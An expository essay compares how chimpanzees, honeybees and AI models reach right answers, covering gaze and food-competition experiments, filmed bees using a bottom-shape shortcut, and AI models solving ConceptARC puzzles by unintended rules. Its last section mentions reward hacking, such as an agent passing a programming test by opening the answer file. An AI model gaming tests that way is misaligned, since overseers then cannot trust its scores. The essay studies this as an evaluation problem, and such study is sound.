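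### Competing for food

In *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?* (2001), Hare, Call and Tomasello argue that begging from humans is an unsuitable test. (Conspecifics are members of the same species.) Chimpanzees nearly always compete for food that one animal can keep to itself, so they may not understand that a person with food is trying to cooperate.

Chimpanzees' gestures to each other seem to be better evidence that they understand seeing. Call (2001), in *Chimpanzee social cognition*, describes observations of 20 young chimpanzees that used silent visual gestures mostly when the other animal was looking at them, but used touch whether or not it was looking. However, the observers judged looking by which way the other animal was facing, so a rule about facing direction could also explain the pattern.

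In 2000 Brian Hare, Josep Call, Michael Tomasello and a colleague published a test based on competition. A dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee waited on opposite sides of a room with two pieces of food. Dominant animals usually take all the food they can see, but here one piece lay on the subordinate's side of a barrier, where the dominant couldn't see it. The subordinate got a small head start, so it had to choose before it saw where the dominant was going. Subordinates took more of the pieces hidden from the dominant than of the visible ones. The preference disappeared when the barrier was transparent, although according to Call these animals had never encountered a transparent barrier while competing for food.

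The 2001 experiments tested whether subordinates also keep track of what a dominant *has* seen. All the food lay on the subordinate's side of a barrier. In some trials the dominant had watched a person hide it there, and in others the dominant's door had stayed shut. In a third kind, the dominant had watched the hiding but missed a later move to a second barrier. Eight of the nine subordinates got more food when the dominant had missed the hiding than when it had watched, and the ninth did equally well either way. The figures were the same when the dominant had missed the move. Performance didn't change over four sessions, so the subordinates do not seem to have learned this during the experiment.

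In a second experiment, the researchers sometimes replaced the dominant that had watched with one that hadn't, and subordinates got more food against the newcomer. In a third, subordinates could choose between a piece of food the dominant knew about and one it didn't, and they showed no clear preference. Hare and colleagues think this was because the nature of the competition had changed. They may be right, but they were explaining a failure they hadn't expected.

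Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli (2002), in *Do Chimpanzees Know What Each Other See?*, tried to repeat the 2000 experiments with Povinelli's seven apes. They distinguish between the food a subordinate ends up with and the food it goes for first. The dominant usually grabs the piece in the open, which leaves the hidden piece for the subordinate, whatever the subordinate understands. Their subordinates did end up with more hidden food, but did not reach for it first. Across three versions of the test, each with 19 pairs of animals, this is how often the subordinate in a pair favoured one piece with its first reaches:

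| Version | Hidden piece | Visible piece | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 pairs | 8 pairs | 7 pairs |
| Second | 6 | 3 | 10 |
| Third | 6 | 5 | 8 |
| All three | 16 | 16 | 25 |

In later experiments, some apes tended to approach the hidden food first, but even they did not distinguish barriers that blocked the rival's view from barriers that didn't.

Hare's group had also recorded first approaches and found a preference for the hidden food. But two experimenters had agreed on each score, with no video to check it against. The replication also had weaknesses. The room was slightly smaller, and because of an error in a preprint, the pieces of food were closer together than in the original, so an ape could occasionally reach for both at once.

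The food counts from 2001 have a similar problem. A dominant that knows where the food is can go straight to it, so a subordinate may get less even if it has no idea what the dominant knows. A more informative measure is how often the subordinate stayed in its room while the dominant's door was still shut. Subordinates stayed more often when the dominant had watched the hiding than when it had seen nothing. But Hare and colleagues concede that the sight of a dominant watching the food might simply have scared them.

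The missed move is a better comparison, because the dominant had watched the original hiding in both cases. Only four subordinates differed between the two cases in how often they stayed in their rooms, and all four stayed more often when the dominant knew where the food was. That would happen by chance one time in 16. This supports Hare and colleagues, but less strongly than the food counts seem to.

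### Rules about behaviour

Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, argue that even perfect results from such contests would not show that chimpanzees think about seeing. A subordinate could avoid food simply because dominants tend to go after food they were facing when a person put it down. When the researchers swap the dominants, the subordinate need only remember which one was present and facing the food. They don't think more controls would help, because any evidence a chimpanzee has that another animal has seen something is also behaviour, and the chimpanzee could respond to the behaviour alone. Povinelli later made much the same argument about ropes and force.

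Chimpanzees live among dominants and have good reason to learn what a dominant does after facing some food, so this rule isn't invented merely to save a theory. But it needs an addition to cover the transparent barrier, such as a requirement that nothing opaque stand between the dominant's eyes and the food.

Povinelli (2004), in *Of apes & men*, argues that a good theory has to explain the failures as well as the successes. In his view, chimpanzees do well when cues appear in their usual combinations and badly when an experimenter recombines them in ways they have never seen, as with a blindfold over the mouth. The look over the shoulder doesn't fit this explanation very well, since the chimpanzees saw that pose daily and still chose at random.

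Povinelli's two arguments are also in tension. The begging experiments suggest that apes have several narrow rules, while the reply to Hare's group is that the apes have a fairly broad category, something like "was there and had a clear view of the food". Both could be true, because the contests never separated the front of the body from the face and the eyes. But in the second argument, Povinelli no longer claims that chimpanzees' knowledge is narrow, only that it is not about minds.

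### Learning from one's own view

Povinelli and Vonk proposed a solution, adapted from a suggestion that the psychologist Cecilia Heyes made in 1998. A chimpanzee first plays with a red bucket and a blue one, and finds that it can see with the blue bucket over its head but not with the red one. It is then shown, for the first time, two people wearing the buckets. If it begs from the person in the blue bucket, it can't be relying on anything it has learned about how people in blue buckets behave. The test works only if the cue is arbitrary, as colour is here, and if the ape has never watched anyone else use the objects.

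Eighteen-month-old infants passed a version of this test in 2008. Andrew Meltzoff and Rechele Brooks let some infants try an ordinary blindfold and others a trick one that looked the same but was see-through up close. The infants who had tried the trick blindfold were more likely to follow a blindfolded adult's gaze. Povinelli and a colleague tested chimpanzees using buckets with visors and got a negative result.

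*The goggles experiment* (Karg, Schmelz and colleagues, 2015) reports two tests with chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda. In the first, 25 chimpanzees spent eight minutes with a mask that was either opaque or see-through up close, and tried the other kind the next day. An experimenter then held a mask to her face and turned towards a target. The chimpanzees looked at the same target in about 60% of trials, whichever mask they had tried. Karg and colleagues suggest that chimpanzees may follow gaze too automatically for the test to work. But in an earlier study, chimpanzees followed a person's gaze about twice as often through a window as when a barrier stood in the way.

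In the second test, a chimpanzee competed with an experimenter for food. It could steal from one of two boxes while she sat behind them, and she pulled the food away if she saw its hand. One box had an opaque lid. The other had a lid of fly screen, which the chimpanzee could see through when the lid was open but not when it was closed. The experimenter could see through it either way. Both lids looked opaque to the chimpanzee when it chose, so it had to remember seeing through the screen earlier and use that experience to judge what the experimenter could see.

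The 18 chimpanzees chose the opaque box about 56% of the time, significantly more than chance. They did about as well when the other lid was plainly transparent. When the experimenter left the room, they had no preference between an opaque lid and a transparent one. Their choices didn't improve over the sessions, so they probably weren't learning from which choices were rewarded.

The effect is real but small. Each chimpanzee had 24 trials with each pair of lids, so 56% means one or two more choices of the opaque box than guessing would give. There is also a gap in the design, because the experimenter left the room only in trials with the transparent lid. Nobody checked whether chimpanzees avoid the screen lid when they are alone. (A simple dislike of its texture is unlikely, since the opaque lid had a layer of the same screen on top.)

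The individual scores don't suggest one ability behind both results. Ten of the 18 chimpanzees chose the opaque box more than half the time when the other lid was transparent, and ten did so when it was a screen. If success with one lid were unrelated to success with the other, about 5.6 chimpanzees should have succeeded with both (10 × 10 / 18), and six did. But with so few trials per animal, even a strong link could have gone unnoticed.

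Karg and colleagues also acknowledge a rival explanation. The chimpanzee may have learned only that one can see through the screen, and then avoided food with a clear line to a competitor's eyes, as chimpanzees ordinarily do. It would still have had to apply to someone else a fact it had learned only from its own view, which the begging rules don't require. But it would not have had to think about what seeing is like for the competitor.

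Kano et al. (2019), in *Great apes use self experience to anticipate*, combined a test of learning from one's own experience with a test of false belief. Apes first learned that a barrier was either opaque or see-through up close, though both kinds looked the same from a distance. They then watched an actor go behind the barrier while someone moved an object that the actor had been watching. Only the apes that knew the barrier as opaque looked ahead to the place where the actor had last seen the object, as if they expected the actor to be mistaken. All the apes watched the same scene, so the difference must come from what they had learned about the barrier, unless it was due to chance. However, the method relies on anticipatory looking, which has replicated poorly in research with children. Dogs failed a broadly similar test, according to *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers*.

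Two other studies, which did not use this safeguard, found that apes respond to false beliefs. *Apes perform like infants in false-belief tasks* (Bugnyar, 2017) discusses one that relied on anticipatory looking. *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* (Buttelmann, Buttelmann and colleagues, 2017) found that apes helped a person differently depending on whether the person's belief was true or false. Finding the same pattern in both looking and helping is useful, but apes could in principle produce both by following a rule about where a person was when an object moved.

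### How widely it applies and what it is about

The two sides disagree less about what chimpanzees can do than their conclusions suggest. Call, who worked on the food contests, thinks chimpanzees have general knowledge about seeing that they can apply to new problems. He compares this knowledge to the intervening variable in the diagram of thirst, but doesn't think it has to include insight into another animal's experience. That is close to Povinelli's view that such variables may represent only behaviour.

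*Minimal theory of mind* gives the example of Hannah, who steals only when nobody's eyes are in view. She benefits because people usually can't see her at those moments, but she doesn't need to think about seeing at all. The begging and food experiments show reasonably well how many situations such an ability covers, but they are much worse at showing whether the animal is thinking about eyes or about sight. That is why the self-experience tests matter so much to both sides.

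*Explaining without language* points out that an alternative explanation doesn't by itself show that chimpanzees lack the concept. It proposes looking instead at whether chimpanzees try to explain behaviour that makes sense only in terms of beliefs. Povinelli mentions tests suggesting that chimpanzees may not look for explanations at all, though he offers this only tentatively.

The results may also disagree partly because different chimpanzees took the tests. The subordinates that failed to reach first for the hidden food all came from the group of seven that had learned the begging rules, while the successes came from chimpanzees at other sites with different histories. But at the sanctuary in Uganda, all but one of the chimpanzees in the box experiment had also taken the mask test. As a group, they used what they had learned from their own view when stealing food, but not when following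 someone's gaze. If they have a single concept of seeing, they don't apply it everywhere it would help.

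## Watching a single attempt: honeybees and the concept of above

Povinelli's group inferred the chimpanzees' rules from the apes' choices over many trials. A similar question arose about honeybees that seemed to have learned the concepts "above" and "below", but their choices alone could not settle it because a much simpler method leads to the same choices. Researchers found evidence for the simpler method by filming what the bees did within each trial before they chose.

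### A new shape and an old cross

Avarguès-Weber (2010) described the original experiments in *Cognition visuelle chez l'abeille Apis mellifera* and published them as a paper in 2011 with Adrian Dyer and Martin Giurfa. A free-flying honeybee entered a Y-shaped maze and reached a small chamber from which it could see down both arms. The back wall of each arm had two black shapes on it, one above the other, and a feeding tube in the middle. One shape, the reference, was the same on every visit. It was a cross for half the bees and a disc for the rest. The other shape changed from visit to visit and was above the reference in one arm and below it in the other. Some bees found sugar water at the "above" pattern and bitter quinine at the "below" pattern, and others found the reverse.

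Each of 20 bees first learned over 15 visits to fly to the reference shape alone, then made 50 visits with pairs of shapes. The transfer test included a shape that had not appeared in those 50 visits, and offered no food. The bees still preferred the arrangement they had learned. In an easier version, with a long horizontal bar as the reference, eight bees chose correctly about 75% of the time.

This success seemed to exclude narrow rules because the experimenters had removed the obvious cues. Both walls showed the same two shapes, so bees could not choose by the amount of black. The shapes also moved around the wall between visits, so bees could not rely on a fixed spot. Avarguès-Weber and colleagues reasoned that bees that had only learned what the patterns looked like would do worse with an unfamiliar shape, while bees with a concept would not. Giurfa (2021), in *Learning of sameness/difference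 relationships by honey bees*, likewise argues, more generally, that simple associations are tied to particular stimuli and so should not carry over to unknown ones.

The transfer test changed only one of the two shapes, however. The cross was as familiar as ever, and its place in the pair gave the answer. A bee could solve every trial by looking at the lower shape and checking whether it was the cross:

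| Pattern on the wall | Lower shape | Bee that learned "above" | Bee that learned "below" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training shape above cross | Cross | Lands | Leaves |
| Training shape below cross | Training shape | Leaves | Lands |
| New shape above cross | Cross | Lands | Leaves |
| New shape below cross | New shape | Leaves | Lands |

The bee doesn't need to recognise the new shape, or even look at it when it is on top. The rule "anything but the cross" applies to every new shape an experimenter could introduce.

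Eight of the bees also took two control tests, which ruled out another shortcut, choosing by the height of the cross. The cross had usually been in the lower half of the wall for "above" bees and in the upper half for "below" bees. When it was in the middle of both walls, with the other shape above or below it, the bees still chose correctly. When it appeared alone, high on one wall and low on the other, they had no preference. But a bee that only checked whether the lowest shape was the cross would have done the same, because the lowest shape was the cross on only one wall in the first test and on both walls in the second.

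### What the cameras recorded

In *High-Speed Videography Reveals How Honeybees Can Turn a Spatial Concept Learning Task*, Guiraud, Roper and Chittka (2018) repeated the version with the cross. They filmed every training visit at 120 frames per second, then watched the 46 hours of film at an eighth of its normal speed. This gave them the dense, trial-by-trial record that microgenetic analysis requires, and also showed the steps inside each trial.

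They considered three methods a bee might use. It might compare the positions of the two shapes, as the concept requires. It might find the cross and check whether the space on one side of it was empty, which comes fairly close to the concept. Or it might look at only the top shape or only the bottom one.

Guiraud and colleagues trained 21 bees but excluded two because the reward had mistakenly been in the same arm too many times in a row. They counted a bee as a learner if it chose correctly on at least 60% of its last 20 visits and on at least 70% of either the first or second ten of those visits. Eleven of the remaining 19 bees met this standard, including four of the nine trained on "above" and seven of the ten trained on "below". In the transfer test, the learners' first choice was correct 63.6% of the time, slightly but significantly above chance.

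The film showed that bees usually went to the bottom shape first, whether or not it was the cross:

| First thing a bee approached in an arm | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Bottom shape | 64.2% |
| Feeder | 22.2% |
| Top shape | 13.7% |

In 58.1% of cases the bee went to a feeder next, whereas a bee comparing the two shapes close up should have moved to the top one. Most bees had a favourite arm and went there first, wherever the reward was. As a group, the learners did not choose the correct arm from the chamber significantly more often than chance. But when they entered the wrong arm, they left without landing 19% of the time, compared with 6.1% for the other bees. Guiraud and colleagues conclude that the successful bees mostly entered an arm by habit or at random, inspected the bottom shape and then decided whether to stay.

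Sorting the visits by what the bee did first supports this. Learners flew straight to a feeder without inspecting either shape on about a fifth of their visits, and chose correctly on only about 52% of those. They chose correctly on about 63% of the rest. Siegler had sorted children's sums by strategy for the same reason, but he had to ask the children what they had done.

### How much the film can prove

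The learners were not very good at the task. Even in their last ten visits, they left the wrong arm only 28.3% of the time, whereas a bee that reliably checked the bottom shape would have left it every time. The standard for counting as a learner was also lenient, since a bee that guessed throughout would have about a 21% chance of meeting it. If all eight bees that failed to meet it were guessing, about two of the eleven learners probably were too.

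The close-up check also doesn't account for all of the learners' success. They made 550 visits and were right on about 330, 55 more than guessing would give. They entered the right arm first on 298 visits, 23 more than expected. They then gained 48 visits by leaving the wrong arm and lost about 16 by leaving the right one, a net gain of 32. The extra 23 could be luck, or some bees could have been judging the patterns from the chamber.

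One bee, B8, may have been doing this. It had done better than average throughout training by deciding close to the wall. In its last ten visits it chose the right arm from the chamber nine times, as concept learning predicts. A bee like this barely changes the group average. If ten bees enter the right arm half the time and one does so 90% of the time, the average is 54%. Howard, Avarguès-Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving arithmetic learning in honeybees and examining how individuals learn*, saw something similar when they trained 14 bees to add and subtract one. The average rose steadily to about 80%, but the individual records differed widely and showed no common pattern.

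B8 is still weak evidence for a concept. If 19 bees all pick arms at random, there is about an 18% chance that at least one will get nine or more out of ten right. Also, a bee that chooses from the chamber may be checking only the bottom shape. In the original maze, which had the same dimensions, the shapes seen from the chamber looked at least twice as wide as a bee needs to detect them, so a bee there might recognise a cross at the bottom.

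Another difficulty is that the learners and the other bees inspected the patterns in much the same order, so looking at the bottom shape first can't explain why the learners succeeded. The film shows where a bee flew, but not which part of the scene it used. A honeybee's eyes take in almost everything around it, so a bee hovering in front of the lower shape may well see the upper one too.

Before the main training, both teams checked that bees preferred the cross, where they had just been fed, to another shape. Neither team repeated this test after the main training, but doing so with the "below" bees could help tell the two explanations apart. The bees would see the cross on one wall and a new shape in the same place on the other. A bee that checks the bottom shape should now avoid the cross, because a cross at the bottom always came with quinine in training. A bee that compares two shapes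 would find only one on each wall, so it would have no reason to give up its old preference.

### Whether the original bees did the same

All the bees in the 2011 study reportedly learned the task, whereas 42% of the filmed bees failed, so the two groups may have used different methods. Guiraud and colleagues left the lid off the maze to get a clear view, and they say weather, light and differences between colonies may have caused the failures.

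Guiraud and colleagues had also changed the feeders. In a pilot study, high-speed film showed that bees could taste the contents of the original type before landing. They brushed the feeder with their antennae as they flew past, too briefly for an observer to notice. The new feeders hid the sugar water inside a tube. Guiraud and colleagues also replaced the patterns after every visit so that no scent could build up. The original team had used fresh patterns only in the tests, so scent may have helped its bees during training, but it can't explain their success in the tests.

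None of the original authors seems to have replied to Guiraud and colleagues directly. Howard, writing with Avarguès-Weber and Dyer, lists "above/below" among the rules honeybees can learn. In *Cognitive neuroscience and miniature brains*, Giurfa (2025) again presents the result as a spatial concept and does not discuss the filmed bees. Giurfa's general argument about transfer doesn't answer Guiraud and colleagues either, because the bottom-shape rule is an association with a particular stimulus, the cross, which was present in the transfer test.

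The argument is stronger for another experiment that Giurfa describes, in which bees learned to match a sample. Bees that had learned to choose the same colour as the one at the entrance then chose the striped pattern that matched the one at the entrance, and some transferred the rule between smells and colours. They had no familiar item to look for in those tests. Guiraud and colleagues would like to see other concept tasks filmed.

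### Bumblebees and half a pattern

*Active vision of bees in a simple pattern discrimination task* (2025), a later study, combined film with tests that removed part of the pattern. In it, 40 bumblebees learned to tell a plus sign from a multiplication sign, which is the same figure turned by 45 degrees. Honeybees had failed at this in a maze that made them choose from a distance. The bumblebees could fly as close as they liked, and after 70 choices they were right more than 90% of the time.

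The bees went first to the lower part of the sign in nearly nine out of ten inspections. Bees that had learned to choose the plus usually scanned the bottom of its vertical bar and then flew up to the feeder. At a multiplication sign, they usually checked the lower left corner, and more than half the time they left without looking at anything else.

The experimenters then showed the bees only half of each sign. The bees could tell the bottom halves apart but not the top halves. When shown only the top halves, many kept hovering in front of the blank space below, where the useful part had been. These results show that the bees depended on the part they inspected, which is the kind of evidence the honeybee study lacks.

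The bumblebee result doesn't show that honeybees solve "above" and "below" in the same way, because the species is different and telling two signs apart didn't require a relation between two objects. The bumblebee paper also describes an earlier experiment in which honeybees chose from a distance. Those honeybees trained with both a rewarded and an unrewarded pattern, and they recognised the top halves as well as the bottom halves. Avarguès-Weber's bees also trained with both kinds of pattern, so they may have learned more of each pattern than the bottom shape.

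### Counting one item at a time

Scanning can simplify other tasks that seem to need a concept. *Bumblebees Use Sequential Scanning of Countable Items in Visual Patterns* reports that bumblebees choosing between two items and four inspected the items one by one rather than taking in the number at a glance. They took longer over larger numbers and rarely went back to an item they had already inspected (less than 1% of the time).

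In *Insect-Inspired Sequential Inspection Strategy*, Vasas and Chittka (2018) used a simulation to show how little a brain would need to do after that. One artificial neuron responds whenever the brightness changes as the bee passes an item. A second registers that a change has happened recently, and a third adds up the changes. The fourth subtracts this total from the second neuron's signal, so its output falls as the bee passes more items. A simulated bee looking for two items leaves if the output drops too low and lands if it finishes the scan before that happens. Given a real bee's flight path as input, the network reproduced that bee's landings and departures.

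The network shows that counting can be easy for an animal that scans this way, but not that bees have such a circuit. Testing whether bees can learn to choose the middle one of three numbers would help to find out. Vasas and Chittka expect that bees using this method could not, because the network processes each pattern separately and never compares two.

An individual may also change methods. B8 seemed to move from close inspection to choosing at a distance. *Bumblebees Learn a Relational Rule but Switch to a Win-Stay/Lose-Switch Heuristic* describes a change in the other direction: after extensive training, the bees stopped using a rule about how the options compared and simply repeated choices that had been rewarded and dropped those that hadn't.

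A record of where an animal looks, and in what order, can therefore show that it is solving a test about a relation by identifying a single object. When a bee is shown a shape above a cross, it may be checking only whether the thing in front of it is a cross. Guiraud and colleagues suggest looking for the same shortcut in pigeons, baboons, capuchins and chimpanzees that have passed similar tests, and in people who have to work out the task without instructions.

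## Whether AI models reach right answers by the intended rule

Honeybees that seemed to have learned "above" may only have been checking the bottom shape, as film of their flights helped to show. AI models that solve puzzles about above and below may also be using a simpler rule than the intended one. Researchers can't film a model at work, but they can ask it to write down its rule with each answer.

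The best-known puzzles of this kind come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019 as a test of humanlike general intelligence. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, then make the same change to a new grid. A pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 later solved 88% of a set of 100 puzzles, and Chollet called the result a breakthrough.

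In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked whether such scores reflect the ability Chollet wanted to measure. They used ConceptARC, a simpler collection of 480 test grids, 30 for each of 16 concepts. They gave the puzzles to o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, once as pictures and once as text with a digit for each colour. The models had to return a finished grid and the rule behind it. The human results came from an earlier study, in which people looked at pictures, drew their answers and described their rules.

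An answer counted only if every cell was right:

| | Text | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 5.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 5.2% |
| People | not tested | 73% |

These figures are for models working without tools. When o3 could write and run Python code, its score on pictures rose to 29.2%, while its score on text hardly changed (75.6%). Some answers failed only because of their format. Claude would have scored 72.5% on text if the graders had accepted grids with formatting errors such as misplaced commas.

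The rules o3 wrote down do not support the conclusion that it reasons about as well as people when given text, or that it can barely reason when given pictures, though its scores alone suggest both.

### The rules behind the right answers

Beger and colleagues sorted the rules into three classes. An *intended* rule captures the concept the puzzle's designers had in mind, an *unintended* rule fits all the example pairs but relies on something else, and an *incorrect* rule does not fit the examples. Four members of the team independently sorted 192 rules, and any two of them agreed about 85% of the time.

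In one puzzle the grid is a single row, and the answer is the colour in the middle. This is the rule o3 gave. Claude's rule was to find the colours that occur least often and, if several tie, to put their code numbers in order and take the second smallest. Some invented rows show how such a rule can succeed and where it breaks down:

| Row | As text | Claude's rule | Middle colour |
|---|---|---|---|
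| Red, red, grey, red, red | 2 2 5 2 2 | Only 5 occurs once, so 5 | 5 |
| Green, magenta, cyan | 3 6 8 | All tie, and the second smallest is 6 | 6 |
| Cyan, green, magenta | 8 3 6 | All tie, and the second smallest is 6 | 3 |

The third row has the same colours as the second in a different order. A person looking at the picture would never think of Claude's rule, because magenta does not come "between" green and cyan. The rule fitted every example in the real puzzle and produced the right answer. Gemini gave nearly the same rule. On one of the above-and-below puzzles, o3 likewise chose which colour should overwrite the other by checking which had the larger number.

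For correct answers only, with the models working from text and allowed to use Python, the rules divided as follows:

| | Intended | Unintended | Incorrect | Unclassifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

If the unclassifiable rules are left out, people gave the intended rule for 91.1% of their correct answers, well above any of the models. But that figure is accurate only if people whose rules were missing or unclear were thinking much like the others. If none of them had the intended rule, the human figure would be 74%, about the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the true gap could easily be smaller than the 91.1% figure suggests. People also never saw the text version, and might have used the digits too if they had. Beger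 and colleagues accept this, but they are arguing against inferring humanlike abstraction from high scores on this text format, and that inference fails whatever people would have done with the digits.

The published shares also make it possible to work out how often each model stated the intended rule over all 480 puzzles, whether or not its grid was right. With Python allowed:

| | Text: right grid | Text: intended rule | Pictures: right grid | Pictures: intended rule |
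|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 57% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 46% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 57% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

On text, o3's accuracy was more than 20 points higher than Claude's, but the two stated the intended rule equally often. Claude more often found the intended rule but got a cell or the format wrong, while o3 more often got the grid right using a different rule. Accuracy on text therefore overstated how often o3 and Gemini had found the intended rule, but not how often Claude had.

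When the puzzles were shown as pictures, accuracy understated how often all three models found the intended rule. The gap was largest for o3 without Python, which stated the intended rule on about 30% of the puzzles but got 5.6% of the grids right. The models often misjudged the size of a grid or put an object slightly out of place, so they could describe a change correctly and still fail to carry it out. In the terms psychologists use for infants, poor visual perception hid part of the models' competence.

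### Whether the stated rule produced the answer

All of this depends on the written rules, and the rule a model writes may not be the one it used. Beger and colleagues found that the written rule matched the accompanying grid in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the model and format, including cases where the grid was wrong.

This check shows that the models' stated rules were connected with their answers, but a model could still have found the grid in some other way and then composed a rule to fit it. Siegler had a better check on children's reports because he could compare them with solution times, which the children had not reported. A comparable check for models would use the stated rule to predict the answer to a *new* grid on which the intended and unintended rules give different answers. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Melanie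 Mitchell, who co-wrote the ConceptARC study, calls stated rules only a first approximation to an explanation.

The rule a model uses in a single attempt is also a poor guide to what it usually does. The team ran 48 of the puzzles three times with each model. The overall share of rules in each class stayed stable, but a model's rule fell into the same class in all three runs for only 54% to 56% of puzzles. Part of this variation may come from the people who classified the rules, since they did not always agree. Even so, the models seem to change methods between attempts, as some children do when they add, so "o3 solved this puzzle by comparing code numbers" describes only one attempt.

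### Whether an unfamiliar rule can be just as general

Beger and colleagues note that unfamiliar patterns can be what a scientist wants from an AI model, and they do not call unintended rules wrong. A defender of the models could go further and argue that some of these rules are as general as the human ones.

Gemini's rule for a puzzle about inside and outside supports this view. The rule turned a magenta cell black if the cell touched a black area that reached the edge of the grid. The team classed this as a stand-in for the idea of containment. But a mathematician would define "outside" in a similar way, as "connected to the edge", and the definition works for tangled shapes that a person could not judge at a glance.

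Other rules are clearly narrower. In a puzzle about stacked shapes, Claude looked for the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This worked on every example because the bottom shape in a stack tends to have pieces missing where other shapes cover it. It would fail if a hollow ring lay on top of a solid square. Of the models' text rules that fitted the examples in the puzzles about stacks, 71% were unintended.

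The new grid in each puzzle is a small transfer test. The published shares show that, with text and Python, o3 stated the intended rule for about 275 puzzles and got 264 of them (96%) right. It stated an unintended rule that fitted the examples for about 137 puzzles and got 76 of them (55%) right.

The comparison is partly circular, so it is weaker evidence than it looks that the unintended rules were less general. The answer key contains whatever the intended rule produces. If two rules fit every example but disagree about the new grid, the puzzle alone doesn't determine which is correct, and the key follows the one its designers found natural. People don't always interpret the puzzles as the designers did either. In *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (2026), Ahn, Do and colleagues recorded every edit that 260 people made while solving ARC puzzles.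 Different people often arrived at the same wrong grid, some directly and others after long exploration or starting over.

A rule's breadth is better measured by whether it still works after changes that should not matter, such as new colours, a larger grid or a quarter turn. Resemblance to human thinking is the wrong measure. A rule based on connection to the edge still works after all of these changes, but one that orders colours by their code numbers fails if the colours are renumbered. Beger and colleagues have a separate reason to prefer human concepts: people can more easily follow and predict a model that uses them. This is a good reason, but it has no bearing on which rule covers more cases.

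They also tried this kind of change on a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.2, replacing the ten digits with symbols such as ! and &. Its average score over two runs fell from 79% to 65% on the public ARC puzzles, and its score on the harder second version of ARC fell from 23% to 15%. A solver that treated the digits only as labels should have done equally well with the symbols. The drop does not prove that GPT-5.2 was doing arithmetic on colours, because the model may have had more practice reading grids of digits. Even without digits, it still solved about two thirds of the original puzzles.

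### The same question sixteen times

The three models in the main ConceptARC study date from 2025 and are far behind current ones. In *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google team tested 18 newer models differently, by checking whether they could get easy questions right every time. The team used 544 questions, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, with an original and three variants that change the names, order or layout but test the same skill.

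The main score estimates how often a model would get a whole family right if it tried each of the four questions four times. The team ran each question six times. If c of the six answers are right, the chance that four of them picked at random are all right is

(number of ways to choose 4 from c) / (number of ways to choose 4 from 6)

This is 1 for six right answers and 5/15, or a third, for five. The family's score is the product of the four results, so a model that gives 23 right answers out of 24 has a success rate of 96% on that family but a consistency score of 33%.

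| | Right on one try | Right on all sixteen |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |

The average in the last column is about 86%. Much of the drop from 97% occurs because each family has sixteen chances to fail. If every try had an independent 97% chance of success, only about 60% of families would be perfect. The models did better because their failures clustered.

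Kelly and colleagues found that failing one of a family's four questions only weakly predicted failing the others, whereas a model that lacked the skill the family tests should tend to fail several. When one of the top twelve models failed anywhere in a family, it usually had trouble with exactly one question and got the other three right on all six runs. Random slips do not explain this well either, since different models often failed on the same question. In one spatial family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, which accounted for 78 wrong answers, against 11 for the other three together.

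So the models mostly had the skill but failed because of something in the particular question. Visual errors, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction, made up 73% of wrong answers. This fits the ConceptARC results on pictures, where models often had the right rule but misread the grid. Another 8% looked more like shortcuts, where the model gave the answer to a well-known riddle and missed a changed detail, or accepted a false premise.

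The test makes models look less reliable than they are in everyday use, because the team kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. It also can't show that models are less consistent than people. Four people tried each original question once and got 91% right on the questions the team kept, but they weren't given the variants or asked to repeat any question. If a person's slips were independent, that rate would produce sixteen right answers in a row about 21% of the time. Slips probably aren't independent, so the real figure is unknown.

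People made the most mistakes on mathematical and rule-following questions and the fewest on pictures, while models showed the reverse. The two sets of questions were not identical, so only the order of difficulty is comparable. The difference in order suggests that people and models reach their answers in different ways, which total scores would not have shown.

### Reading the working

On longer problems, a researcher can read the steps as well as the answer. For *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 step-by-step solutions that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote to 79 very hard physics questions. Physicists looked for the first false step in 174 of the solutions. Two AI models debated all 237, and the lead author settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label.

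The final answer was right in 154 solutions (65%), but 24 of those contained a false step. The success rate falls to 55% if we count only right answers with no false step.

The team marked the first false statement in each solution whether or not the answer depended on it, so some of the 24 may have contained a slip that made no difference, and not have been right by luck. Labelling was also difficult. The physicists and the AI models agreed on whether a solution contained an error in 79% of the cases they both judged, and the lead author decided the label for 16 of the 24. One right answer in six is therefore a rough estimate of how many had flawed working. It is an upper limit on how many depended on the flaw only if the readers missed no errors.

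Transcripts of AI *agents*, models that carry out long tasks with tools, can be more informative than written solutions. They record the commands an agent ran and the files it opened, so a reader does not have to rely on the agent's description of its method. If an agent passes a programming test by finding the answer file, the score records only a pass, while the transcript shows that the agent opened the file. Yeadon and colleagues compare their 24 solutions to *reward hacking*, in which a model produces an acceptable result by an unacceptable route. Repeating the task matters for agents too. Kelly and colleagues cite research showing that agents' accuracy has improved faster than their consistency.

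### Proofs that nobody could have memorised

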